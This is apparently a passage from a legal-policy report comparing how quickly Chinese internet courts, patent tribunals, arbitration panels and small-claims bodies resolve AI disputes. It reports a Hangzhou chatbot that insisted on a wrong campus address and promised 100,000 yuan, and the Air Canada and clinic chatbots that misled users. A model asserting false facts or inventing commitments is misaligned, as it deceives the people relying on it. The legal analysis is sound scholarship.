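On April 23, 2024, the Beijing Internet Court decided a third kind of case, *Yin v Company A and Others* (WIPO, 2025). A company had used recordings of Yin, a voice actor, to build a text-to-speech product without Yin's consent. The court held that the synthetic voice infringed Yin's personality rights, which in Chinese law protect a person's name, image, voice, reputation and privacy. It was enough that listeners could recognise the voice as Yin's.

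In June 2025, a chatbot gave the wrong campus address to a user asking about university admissions. When the user objected, the chatbot replied that the address was correct, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that the user sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Neither side appealed. The dispute took about seven months from the first question to the judgment. By comparison, the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023 over false statements by its chatbot, and a Georgia court ruled for the company 23 months later.

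The Hangzhou judges made two decisions that could affect every chatbot. According to Liang, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, they refused to treat the chatbot's promise as the company's own, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's agent. They also classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, but a service provider is normally liable only if it was careless. The chatbot's error alone therefore did not make the company liable, and the company had given users clear warnings and taken reasonable technical precautions.

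Judge Conway let *Garcia* continue on the opposite basis, that a chatbot app can be a product. Garcia's son had died, whereas a wrong campus address does little harm. A rule made in a case about an address might look much less attractive when the next claimant has lost a child. Neither party appealed the address case, so no higher court tested the rule.

### From trial courts to national guidance

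The voice case shows how a Chinese trial ruling can gain authority without an appeal. On May 26, 2025, thirteen months after the judgment, the Supreme People's Court included it in a set of "typical cases". China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) compares this to an American court marking a decision as precedential. The comparison is useful but overstates the ruling's authority, because typical cases are not binding. In June 2025 the court published six more typical cases on personality rights, two of which involved misuse of AI, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases on AI Voice, Face-Swapping & Cyberbullying* (2025).

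By then the top court had begun to write general rules. It set up a drafting group in 2025, according to *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) on Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog by Susan Finder, a specialist on the court. The drafters reviewed AI cases in the national case database and questions judges had sent to an internal answers platform. That platform had recorded over 890,000 responses by the end of 2025, most of them not public, according to Zhu and Finder. In March 2026 a senior judge, Li Jian, said the court would draw rules from individual rulings, MLex reported in *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026).

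On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a document of 24 articles on AI disputes, usually called the Opinions. Its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), describes the document as the first set of rules on such disputes from any country's highest court.

The court saved time by issuing a policy document instead of a judicial interpretation, which is its most formal kind of rule and binds lower courts. It chose this form because, as Finder notes, judicial interpretations are meant to last and are often slow to draft. Zhao (2026), in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, writes that opinions of this kind create no new law but carry considerable practical authority with judges. The court can presumably also revise them more easily than interpretations when the technology changes.

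Finder suspects that the court timed the release to coincide with President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda. American appeals judges have no comparable political reason to publish by a particular week.

Several articles follow the trial rulings closely. Under Article 4, a person can sue anyone who uses their voice without consent as training material for a recognisable imitation. Article 3 makes fault the general basis of liability for harm involving AI, unless a statute provides otherwise. Zhao reports that the court chose this rule partly to avoid imposing excessive liability on a young industry.

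The Opinions also narrow the gap between the two Ultraman judgments. Liu (2026) reported from the press conference, in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, that a company cannot escape liability just because an AI system generated the infringing picture. Judges must match each party's liability to its control over the system and the care it owed. They should consider who supplied the training data, what precautions the company took and how much it earned. This test is closer to Hangzhou's approach, although the Guangzhou operator would probably still have lost because of its weak precautions.

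| Question | First internet court ruling | The 2026 Opinions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person own copyright in an AI image? | Yes, if their choices shaped it (Beijing, November 2023) | Left open | No national answer after 33 months |
| Is an operator liable for infringing images? | Yes, directly (Guangzhou, February 2024) | Depends on control, care and fault | 31 months |
| Does cloning a voice without consent infringe the speaker's rights? | Yes (Beijing, April 2024) | Yes | 28 months |
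| Is a developer liable for a chatbot's mistake? | Only if at fault (Hangzhou, January 2026) | Fault is the general rule | About 8 months |

The Guangzhou case was filed in January 2024, and national guidance on the question it raised came about 32 months later. That is almost as long as the median American appeal takes, counted from the first filing. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Chinese system, because the Opinions apply nationwide and cover dozens of questions. But China's lead is much larger for first rulings than for national rules.

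Two of the procedural changes could shorten future cases. In a copyright claim against a developer, the claimant has to show only that the AI system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the claimant's work. If the developer denies infringement, it must produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. This rule might have shortened the fight over OpenAI's records in the *Times* case. But it could be a heavy burden on a small developer that has kept poor records or built on someone else's model.

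The other change lets a higher court take over a case from a lower one if the case could set a rule or needs a uniform answer, according to the People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). This would bring an important question to senior judges at the start, rather than after years in a trial court, as happened in *Ross*.

### Urgent orders against deepfakes

A judgment after seven months does little to help someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video, which can spread within hours. Article 997 of China's Civil Code already lets people ask a court for an order stopping a violation of their personality rights if it is happening or about to happen and could cause irreparable damage. Lawyers generally treat the order as separate from a lawsuit, so the victim does not need to sue for damages first. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court announced plans to use these orders more, according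 to MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025).

Article 8 of the Opinions applies the remedy to AI. Si Yanli, a senior official at the court, gave the example of a victim with evidence that someone had used AI to put the victim's face into a sexual rumour. If the victim meets the legal test, a judge can order the person responsible to stop, and can order internet platforms and AI providers to take measures against further harm. The power over platforms and providers may matter more in practice, because the person who made a deepfake is often anonymous while the platform is easy to find.

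To get an order under Article 997, a victim has to show that the image is of them, that the use is unlawful and that delay would cause lasting damage. The court doesn't have to settle any difficult question about AI, so quick decisions are realistic. However, the article sets no deadline for the judge, so how soon a victim gets relief still depends on how quickly the local court acts.

People do not have to go to court first to challenge harmful content that an AI system generates on its own. Under Article 7 of the Opinions, they can notify the provider, supplying initial evidence and proof of identity. A provider that fails to act promptly becomes liable for the resulting damage. Si defended this approach by arguing that providers cannot predict every prompt or check every result, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026).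 This could help victims faster than a judge could, but the first victim of a false statement has to discover it before anyone has a duty to remove it.

### The two questions the court would not answer

The Opinions do not settle whether AI output can be copyrighted or whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian said views had diverged widely during drafting and the court needed more experience. Finder adds that the court's judicial committee, which approves such documents, received the draft with those issues already set aside.

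These are the questions that matter most to publishers, artists and investors. The Beijing court answered the first one in November 2023, but nearly three years of further cases did not produce agreement. Faster procedure would not have removed that disagreement. The Supreme People's Court could have imposed an answer, but it would have risked choosing the wrong one for the whole country.

Its restraint means that developers and copyright owners still lack a rule on training with copyrighted works. The Opinions do settle a related issue by generally allowing training on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has objected or the effect on them is serious.

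### What critics doubt

Courts working at this speed may reason less thoroughly. The Guangzhou judges did not decide a third copyright claim, over making the images available online, because they had already found infringement on two others. Bird & Bird could not tell whether anyone had asked the judges to examine the prompts. The prompts matter because American defendants have argued that claimants use carefully chosen requests to make models copy. These omissions were reasonable for a 10,000-yuan award, but they make the judgment less useful to other courts than the detailed trial opinion in *Ross*.

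A more serious criticism is that Chinese courts have a duty to support the AI industry. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in *China's Short-Sighted AI Regulation* (2023) that the Beijing image ruling served a wider effort to overtake the United States in AI. The judgment partly supports her, because the court openly reasoned that copyright would encourage people to create with the newest tools. The Opinions go further by making support for innovation one of three basic principles and telling judges to tolerate failure. In March 2026 the top court's president told the national legislature that courts had left the industry room to make mistakes (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

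American judges also consider innovation, which fair use partly exists to protect, but no higher court above them has a stated policy of helping the AI industry. The Chinese results so far are mixed. Voice actors won a clear right, and the operators lost both Ultraman cases. But the awards in those two cases were only 3% and 10% of the sums claimed, so they may deter companies less than the findings of liability suggest.

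Scholars have also worried about technology companies' influence over the internet courts. Alibaba supplied technology to the Hangzhou court, and its shopping and payment businesses are regular parties there. None of the AI judgments described here shows that these ties affected the outcome. The drafting of the Opinions is a more concrete reason for concern. The court that drafted them consulted industry representatives, officials, selected experts and local courts but, as Finder notes, did not consult the general public, so deepfake victims and freelance illustrators, for example, had no formal way to comment on the draft.

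## What do specialised patent tribunals show about speed?

Expert patent tribunals provide better evidence than China's internet courts on whether a specialised forum can be both fast and accurate. They are older, they publish detailed statistics, and outside researchers have counted how often appeals judges overturn their decisions.

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. The numbered claims at the end of the patent define what that right covers. A rival sued for infringement usually argues that its product falls outside the claims and that the patent office should never have granted them. Either argument can depend on details of chemistry or software that a generalist judge has never encountered, so legislators have repeatedly moved patent disputes to specialists.

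### Inter partes review, step by step

The US Congress created inter partes ("between the parties") review in 2011 as a quicker and cheaper way to challenge a patent than a lawsuit. Technically trained judges on the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), conduct the reviews. The patent statute, *Title 35—Patents* (govinfo), sets their deadlines.

Suppose a competitor sues a start-up over software that finds tumours in X-rays. The start-up has a year from receiving the complaint to petition the USPTO to review the patent. It can argue only that earlier patents or printed publications described the invention or made it obvious. The patent owner normally has three months to respond. The USPTO's director then has three months to decide whether to begin, or "institute", a review, and may do so only if the start-up has a reasonable likelihood of defeating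 at least one of the patent's claims. Neither side can appeal that decision.

If the review goes ahead, the parties exchange far less evidence than in a lawsuit. They can question witnesses who gave written testimony for the other side, but any further discovery must be necessary in the interest of justice. The patent owner can propose narrower claims to replace the disputed ones, and either side can ask for an oral hearing. The board has to decide within a year of starting the review, although the director can add up to six months for good cause under section 316 (govinfo). The board rarely misses the deadline. The process takes about 18 months from petition to final decision, roughly half the median time to trial in district court.

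The start-up also needs to show only that a claim is more likely than not invalid, while a court would require clear and convincing evidence. In return, once the board has issued a final decision, the start-up cannot argue in court any ground that it raised, or reasonably could have raised, in the review. This prevents a losing challenger from starting again in court.

Challengers who get as far as a final decision usually win. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the board issued final decisions on 244 petitions, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). It found all the claims invalid in 149 of them (61%), some claims invalid in 46 and none invalid in 49. These rates can't be applied to American patents in general, because challengers pick weak patents and the director screens out weak petitions.

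### The wait moves to the appeals court

The losing side can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide. By the end of February 2026, the court had upheld the board on every issue in 1,112 inter partes appeals (75%) and overturned it on every issue in 180 (12%), according to Rice (2026), in *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics For December 2025*. Another 10% had mixed results. The share upheld in full varies from year to year, and was 84% in 2024 according to Mondaq's *Trending at the PTAB*.

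For appeals from district courts, the share affirmed is around two-thirds, according to Sterne Kessler's *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals* (2026). The board's decisions are therefore upheld at least as often as those of trial courts that take about twice as long. The comparison favours the board, though, because the Federal Circuit defers to the board's findings of fact but reconsiders many district court rulings from scratch. Rice also found that 41% of the court's decisions on the board's reviews were affirmances without an opinion. These end the dispute but set no precedent, and outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

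Congress set a deadline for the board but not for the Federal Circuit, and the appeal is now the slower stage. Sterne Kessler reports that the median appeal from the USPTO or a district court took more than 20 months in 2025. Bagatell's *Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2025* reports that the court decided many more cases that year and still fell further behind. Adding the two stages gives about 38 months from petition to appeals ruling, compared with a median of 33.9 months for all federal appeals, counted from the first filing in the lower court.

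### How policy closed the forum

The deadlines do not help a challenger whose petition the director declines to hear. The statute sets conditions for starting a review but never requires the director to start one. The director can therefore reject a strong petition for reasons unrelated to the patent's validity, which lawyers call a discretionary denial.

These denials used to be less common. In each year from 2022 to 2024, the USPTO agreed to hear over two-thirds of petitions, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Trends in IPR Institution Rates Under Director Squires* (2026). In February 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had restrained discretionary denials. In March Stewart took over those decisions from the board and widened the grounds for them. Stewart could now deny a petition because the patent had been in force long enough for its owner to have "settled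 expectations" about it. According to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*, the share of petitions that led to a review fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the second and 23% in the third.

In October 2025, Stewart's successor, John Squires, took over the rest of the decision on whether to begin a review. He also proposed a rule that would require the USPTO to refuse a petition if an earlier proceeding had upheld the claims, if a court would probably rule on validity first, or if the challenger would not give up its novelty and obviousness arguments elsewhere (Crouch, 2025, *All Quiet on the PTAB Front*).

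Between October 2025 and June 2026, the USPTO's director refused 407 of 681 petitions (60%) on discretionary grounds, according to *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026). Overall, 38% of petitions led to a review, down from 68% two years earlier. The figure was 34% for electrical and computer patents, which include most AI patents. Challengers also filed fewer petitions, with 395 in those nine months, or about 44 a month. In the previous twelve months they filed 1,433, or about 119 a month, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025).

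A serious argument for the restrictions is that a fast-track tribunal saves little time if it adds a second proceeding instead of replacing the first. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for strong patent rights, cites USPTO figures showing that more than 80% of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the same challenger is attacking the same patent. It adds that 54% of petitions are one of several against a single patent. However, most of the overlap follows from the statute's design, since companies usually file petitions because they have been sued. District judges also often pause the lawsuit while the board works, and refusing the petition leaves the start-up in court, which is slower.

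Challengers had almost no way to contest the new policy. Motorola Solutions asked the Federal Circuit to restore reviews that Stewart had cancelled after they began, and the court declined in November 2025.

The forum has since partly reopened. Squires refused 15% of petitions on discretionary grounds in September 2026, and since November 16, panels of the board's judges have again decided whether the rest are strong enough to hear, according to Squires and Duffy's *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (2026). The memo attributes the lower refusal rate to parties adapting to the director's criteria. That is probably right, but one way to adapt is not to file, so the rate is weak evidence of how many challengers have regained access. The White House was still reviewing the proposed bars in October 2026 and had held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents, according to Law360's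 *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*. Congress did not amend the statute in these two years.

### Europe's Unified Patent Court

The Unified Patent Court opened on June 1, 2023, and now covers eighteen EU countries, so one judgment can replace separate national lawsuits. The agreement that created it calls for "expeditious and high-quality decisions", as Mondaq's *UPC Fact Check* notes, and the court's rules set a goal of holding the final hearing within about a year. Technically qualified judges can join the legal judges on a panel.

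The court has come close to that target. Infringement cases took 13 months on average, according to ip fray's *UPC infringement actions average 13 months, 2025 annual report reveals* (2026). The average may rise, because the court is new and its slowest cases are still pending and not yet counted. The European Patent Office's *Operation Unitary Patent System* calls the court "fast and effective", but the office grants the patents that the court enforces, so it is not a neutral source.

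Urgent orders come much sooner. Three weeks after the court opened, its Düsseldorf division ordered a company to stop offering certain electric bicycles during a trade fair. It issued the order without a hearing, on the day the patent owner applied. By December 2025, the court had received 91 applications for such provisional measures and 494 infringement actions, according to Bristows' *Official UPC Year in Review*.

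*10x Genomics v. NanoString* shows the risk. On the court's opening day, 10x asked for an order against a rival's product for detecting molecules in cells. The Munich division granted it in September 2023, for all seventeen countries then in the system. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal lifted the order because it thought the patent was probably invalid. NanoString, which was fighting 10x in several countries, had filed for bankruptcy earlier that month. The first decision took under four months and the appeal about five, so the court corrected its mistake quickly, but NanoString had to obey the order until then.

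Judges within the court still disagree about when to act urgently. In April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned the Paris division on that point, according to ip fray's *UPC Roundup (1 week)* (2026).

### Section 337 and the border

Under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, a company with an American industry to protect can complain to the US International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, that imports infringe its patent. The commission decides within about 30 days whether to investigate. An administrative law judge then sets a target date for finishing the investigation, commonly 16 to 18 months away, and holds a trial without a jury. The commissioners review the result. They can exclude the product from the country but cannot award damages.

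Until 1994 the statute set a firm limit of 12 months, or 18 in complicated cases. Congress removed it after an international trade panel found that the procedure discriminated against foreign goods, partly because their makers faced a faster and harsher process than American manufacturers did in court.

The target dates also slip. The medical technology company Masimo complained in June 2021 that the blood-oxygen sensor in Apple's watches infringed its patents, and the commission ordered the watches excluded in October 2023, 28 months later. Apple disabled the feature on watches for the American market and kept selling them. In August 2025, it introduced a redesigned version of the feature that US customs officials had accepted. An AI developer could change its product far more easily than Apple changed its watches.

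The commission's patent rulings do not bind district courts either, so a company that loses before the commission can argue the same points again in a lawsuit. The parties still need a Federal Circuit ruling to get a lasting rule. Sterne Kessler found that appeals from the commission took even longer than other Federal Circuit appeals in 2025, although there are few of them.

### One appeals court for all patents

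Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982, largely because the regional appeals courts treated patents so differently that litigants raced to file in the friendliest region. Its patent rulings bind every federal district court and the USPTO, which is a large advantage for keeping pace with technology. The *Ross* copyright ruling, by contrast, binds district courts in only one region.

Rochelle Dreyfuss, a law professor at New York University, studied the court's first years in *The Federal Circuit* (1989) and judged them largely a success because patent law had become more precise and consistent. She also took seriously the worry that judges who see so many patents might come to favour patent owners. In *Specializing the Courts* (2011), the political scientist Lawrence Baum was more doubtful about specialised courts in general, arguing that their gains in expertise, efficiency and uniformity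 are less certain than their advocates assume. Specialisation can also push the law in one direction, since interest groups care a great deal about who sits on such a court, and its judges may come to see their job as serving a particular policy.

The early record of the Federal Circuit fits that concern. Allison and Lemley, in *Empirical Evidence on the Validity of Litigated Patents* (1998), found that courts upheld 54% of the patents whose validity they decided between 1989 and 1996. The figure had been about a third in the decades before the court existed. Some of the rise may reflect changes in which patents owners chose to defend. But the Supreme Court concluded that the Federal Circuit had gone too far. In 2006, it rejected the lower court's practice of ordering infringers to stop in almost every case, and in 2007 it made patents on obvious combinations easier to defeat.

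By contrast, patent owners fared poorly overall in 2025, according to Bagatell, and the court found a disputed claim eligible for a patent only once all year. A specialised court's leaning can evidently change, but the main corrections here came about 25 years after the court opened. One drawback of uniformity was that no other appeals court was applying a different rule that might have exposed the problem. For this reason Craig Nard and John Duffy, in *Rethinking Patent Law's Uniformity Principle* (2007), proposed letting at least one more appeals court hear patent cases. Duffy is now the USPTO's general counsel and co-signed the November 2026 memo.

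### Do specialists interpret patents better?

Before judges can decide whether a product infringes a patent, they have to decide what the patent's claims mean. Kimberly Moore found in 2001 that district judges had got this wrong in 33% of the cases that reached the Federal Circuit. Anderson and Menell, in *Informal Deference* (2014), found that the reversal rate for disputed terms fell from 38% to about 26% after the court clarified its method for interpreting claims in 2005. Parties could go through years of discovery and a trial, then learn on appeal that the jury had used the wrong definition.

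These rates do not measure error well. Parties appeal the hardest terms, and for most of this period the Federal Circuit gave the trial judge's reading no formal weight, so a reversal could simply mean that two competent readers disagreed about an ambiguous phrase.

Still, if expertise made a large difference, experienced judges should be reversed less often. David Schwartz's *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008) found no strong evidence that district judges improved as the Federal Circuit reviewed more of their interpretations. His *Courting Specialization* (2009) compared district judges with the ITC's administrative law judges, who hear little except patent disputes and work to target dates, and found no evidence that the ITC's judges were more accurate. Judged by reversals, both the deadlines and the expertise had little visible effect on accuracy.

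### An AI question in 29 months

*Recentive v. Fox* is a good example of how the patent system can handle a new question. Recentive Analytics owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and draw up "network maps", which set what each television station broadcasts and when. It sued Fox in Delaware in November 2022. Fox moved to dismiss, arguing that the patents covered only an abstract idea, which is not patentable under American law. The judge agreed in September 2023, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal on April 18, 2025.

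The Federal Circuit applied the test from the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision (2014). A judge first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an inventive concept that makes it eligible for a patent. This was the first time the court had applied the test to machine-learning patents, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. Recentive had used ordinary methods on a new kind of data and had not invented a better way to train a model. The court held that patents which "do no more than claim the application of generic machine learning" to new data are invalid, as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025).

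The first ruling took about ten months and the binding rule under 29, compared with 33 months in *Thaler* and 77 in *Ross*. The time was saved in the trial court, where the judge, as in *Thaler*, could answer the legal question without discovery, in this case by reading the patents. The specialised court took 19 months to decide the appeal, four more than in *Ross*. Its contribution was that the ruling applied nationwide from the day of the decision.

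The board, though faster, could not have decided this question in inter partes review, which covers only novelty and obviousness and not whether an invention is the kind of thing that can be patented. Post-grant review allows that argument, but only in the first nine months after the USPTO grants a patent, and the USPTO counted just 40 petitions for it between October 2025 and June 2026.

The ruling also did not fully settle what AI companies can patent. In September 2025, a review panel convened by Squires revived a Google DeepMind application on training a model to do new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report* describes this as part of a softening of the USPTO's policy on eligibility. The decision is compatible with *Recentive* because the invention improved the training itself. But courts can still invalidate patents the USPTO grants, so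 an owner can now obtain an AI patent under the more generous policy and lose it in litigation years later.

### Ownership, not injury

All these forums decide who owns an invention and what others may do with it, so none of them could have heard Megan Garcia's claim over her son's death or the Benavides family's claim against Tesla.

Inter partes review is fast partly because its judges have the narrow task of comparing a patent with older documents. Most of the parties are companies that can afford more than $50,000 in official fees before paying a lawyer. An injury case over a chatbot requires evidence of what it told a particular person, what that person already intended, and whether a different design would have prevented the harm. Getting that evidence takes discovery of the kind the family in *Benavides* needed.

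The US Constitution is another obstacle to copying the model. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed the board to cancel patents without a jury because the government grants patent rights and Congress can let an agency reconsider the grant. A wrongful death claim is a private dispute of the kind that American courts have traditionally given to juries. An AI tribunal for such claims would need a different legal basis or the consent of both sides.

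## Can arbitration and online dispute panels set precedent?

Both sides can avoid the jury problem by agreeing to let an arbitrator or online panel decide. These forums sometimes reach a decision within two or three months, but their decisions do not bind courts. They can still shape the law if later decision-makers read them and choose to follow them, which requires that the decisions be available to people outside the dispute.

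### Domain names

A company that finds its trademark in someone else's web address can take the dispute to a panel under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) instead of suing. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system, adopted the policy in 1999. Everyone who registers a .com address must accept the policy, so the panels' authority comes from a contract.

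Suppose a stranger registers an AI start-up's name as a domain name and demands $50,000 for it. The start-up files a complaint with an approved provider, usually the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and pays $1,500 for a single panelist. It has to prove that the domain name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant both registered and used it in bad faith. The registrant has 20 days to respond. The panelist, typically a trademark lawyer, then decides from the written submissions, normally within 14 days of appointment. The procedure takes about two months. There is no discovery, and the panelist can only cancel or transfer the registration, not award damages.

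WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain name cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Other providers made about 44% of the year's decisions, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*. Anguilla's country code, .ai, ranked third among country codes in WIPO filings. One 2025 decision is numbered DAI2025-0060, which suggests there were at least 60 .ai cases that year.

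Providers publish the decisions with reasons. Panelists don't have to follow earlier decisions, but they usually do. In one of the earliest cases, *Telstra v. Nuclear Marshmallows* (2000), the registrant of telstra.org had hidden its identity and done nothing with the address. The policy requires bad-faith "use", and the panelist decided that keeping a famous name without using it could count in those circumstances. Panels still apply that reading.

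WIPO also compiles a guide, the *WIPO Overview*, which gives the view most panels take on each recurring question and cites the decisions behind it. Earlier editions recorded both sides where panelists disagreed, for example on whether a critic may use a company's name for a protest site. ICANN has never substantially rewritten the policy, so panelists have had to adapt a 1999 text to new uses of the web. They normally give little weight to the ending of a web address. In the .ai case, however, the ending was part of the complainant's trademark, and the panel took this as a sign that the registrant was targeting the company rather than simply choosing ordinary words. Another 2025 panel set out stricter scrutiny for complaints and responses written with AI.

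This system strongly favours complainants. In the second quarter of 2025, panels transferred the address in 2,840 of 3,015 decisions (94.2%) and refused the complaint in 153, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025). Many of these cases are plain fraud, and the registrant never replies. But the complainant chooses the provider, which gives providers a reason to please trademark owners. In *Fair.com?* (2001), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist found that complainants won more than 80% of cases before a single panelist and about 60% before panels of three. Part of that gap must arise because registrants with a real defence are more likely to pay for a larger panel.

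A registrant who loses a domain-name case before a panel has ten business days to sue before the registrar transfers the domain. American judges then decide the dispute afresh. In August 2000, a WIPO panelist awarded barcelona.com to the city council of Barcelona, less than three months after the complaint. Almost three years later, in June 2003, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled for the travel business that had registered the domain, because American trademark law does not protect a purely geographical name.

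### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for a partial refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree.

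Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online forum for small claims of up to C$5,000. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from the documents, without a hearing. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, came on February 14, 2024, a year after the employee's admission.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because he took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had failed to take the reasonable care it owed its customers, and Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or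 C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The Moffatt decision binds no court, and later tribunal members can depart from it. It is also a weak basis for a rule because Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented Air Canada, which did not file the contract terms it relied on or explain how its chatbot worked. Within days, Steve Hedley, a law professor in Ireland, told colleagues by email that it was a "low-level decision" and "only rather superficially analyzed", although he expected many similar cases (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Rivers, the tribunal member, did not have to decide what precautions would have been enough, unlike the Hangzhou court in the campus-address case.

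Lawyers abroad still cite *Moffatt*. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, used it to warn companies that they remain liable for their AI tools, while noting that *Moffatt* is not a court decision. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses it alongside a recent judgment from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. In the German case, a clinic's chatbot had wrongly described its two doctors as specialists in plastic surgery. The judges rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, held the doctors responsible and ordered an end to the false claims.

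The German judges applied a statute on unfair competition, so their agreement with *Moffatt* is not evidence that it influenced them. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give the answer far more authority than a small-claims tribunal can. California legislated without waiting for the courts. Its 2025 statute, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

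*Moffatt* probably drew so much attention abroad because it was free to read, it explained its answer in a few pages, and hardly anyone else had ruled on the point. Readers in other countries can judge its reasoning regardless of who wrote it. A decision based on so little evidence would persuade few people on a harder question, such as whether a chatbot's design caused a suicide.

### The Copyright Claims Board

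The illustrator in San Francisco who wants to sue an image generator has a cheaper option than federal court. Since June 2022, the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal of three specialists within the US Copyright Office, has decided copyright claims worth up to $30,000. It cannot issue injunctions. If the company opts out within 60 days of receiving the claim, the proceeding ends and the illustrator would have to go to federal court to pursue the claim.

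Copyright Claims Board proceedings that ended in a determination took 518 days on average, and contested ones took 615, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026). A Senate committee had hoped that the board would decide within six months to a year. Copyright cases in federal court took a median of 543 days to reach summary judgment and 832 to reach trial.

Much of the delay comes before anyone argues the case. The Copyright Claims Board spends up to three-quarters of its time checking whether claims meet the legal requirements, and claimants without lawyers often fail this check. Even a claim with no problems takes about ten months because of the opt-out period and the exchange of evidence. By March 2026, according to *CCB Statistics and FAQs* (2026), the board had received 1,920 claims and issued 47 final determinations, 22 of them by default. It had dismissed 787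 claims at the initial check, and another 168 ended because the respondents opted out.

The public can search the Copyright Claims Board's proceedings online, but under the statute, published on GovInfo, nobody may cite the board's determinations as precedent in any court or before the board itself. The board has to follow the federal courts. Where they conflict, it applies the law of the place where the claimant could have sued, as Copyright Alliance's *Decisions by the Copyright Claims Board* explains. The board would therefore start from *Ross* if a claim about AI training belonged in Delaware, but would have no binding answer to apply if the claim belonged in San Francisco.

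The ban on precedent is reasonable given how little review there is. A losing party can ask the board to reconsider a clear error and, if it refuses, can ask the head of the Copyright Office to review the refusal for abuse of discretion. A federal court can change the ruling only for reasons such as fraud, a board that exceeded its authority, or an excusable default, so an ordinary mistake about fair use would stand. If such a ruling guided other cases, a dispute between two people without lawyers would set the rule for everyone.

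### Europe's platform dispute bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave harmful material up before any certified body that covers the dispute. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays all the fees. The decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, and users can still go to court.

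Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, taking 65 days on average. It overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 63% of decisions to leave material up and 52% of decisions to remove it. In the other 72% of cases, the platform never supplied the content, and the centre found for the user by default.

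Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that nearly 90% of TikTok cases ended in line with User Rights' recommendation, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Some of the article's writers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful, although the low Meta figure does not help their case.

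People who complain tend to have better cases, so the overturn rates do not measure how often platforms err in general. The complainant also chooses the forum, as in domain name disputes, and a body known for siding with platforms would attract few users.

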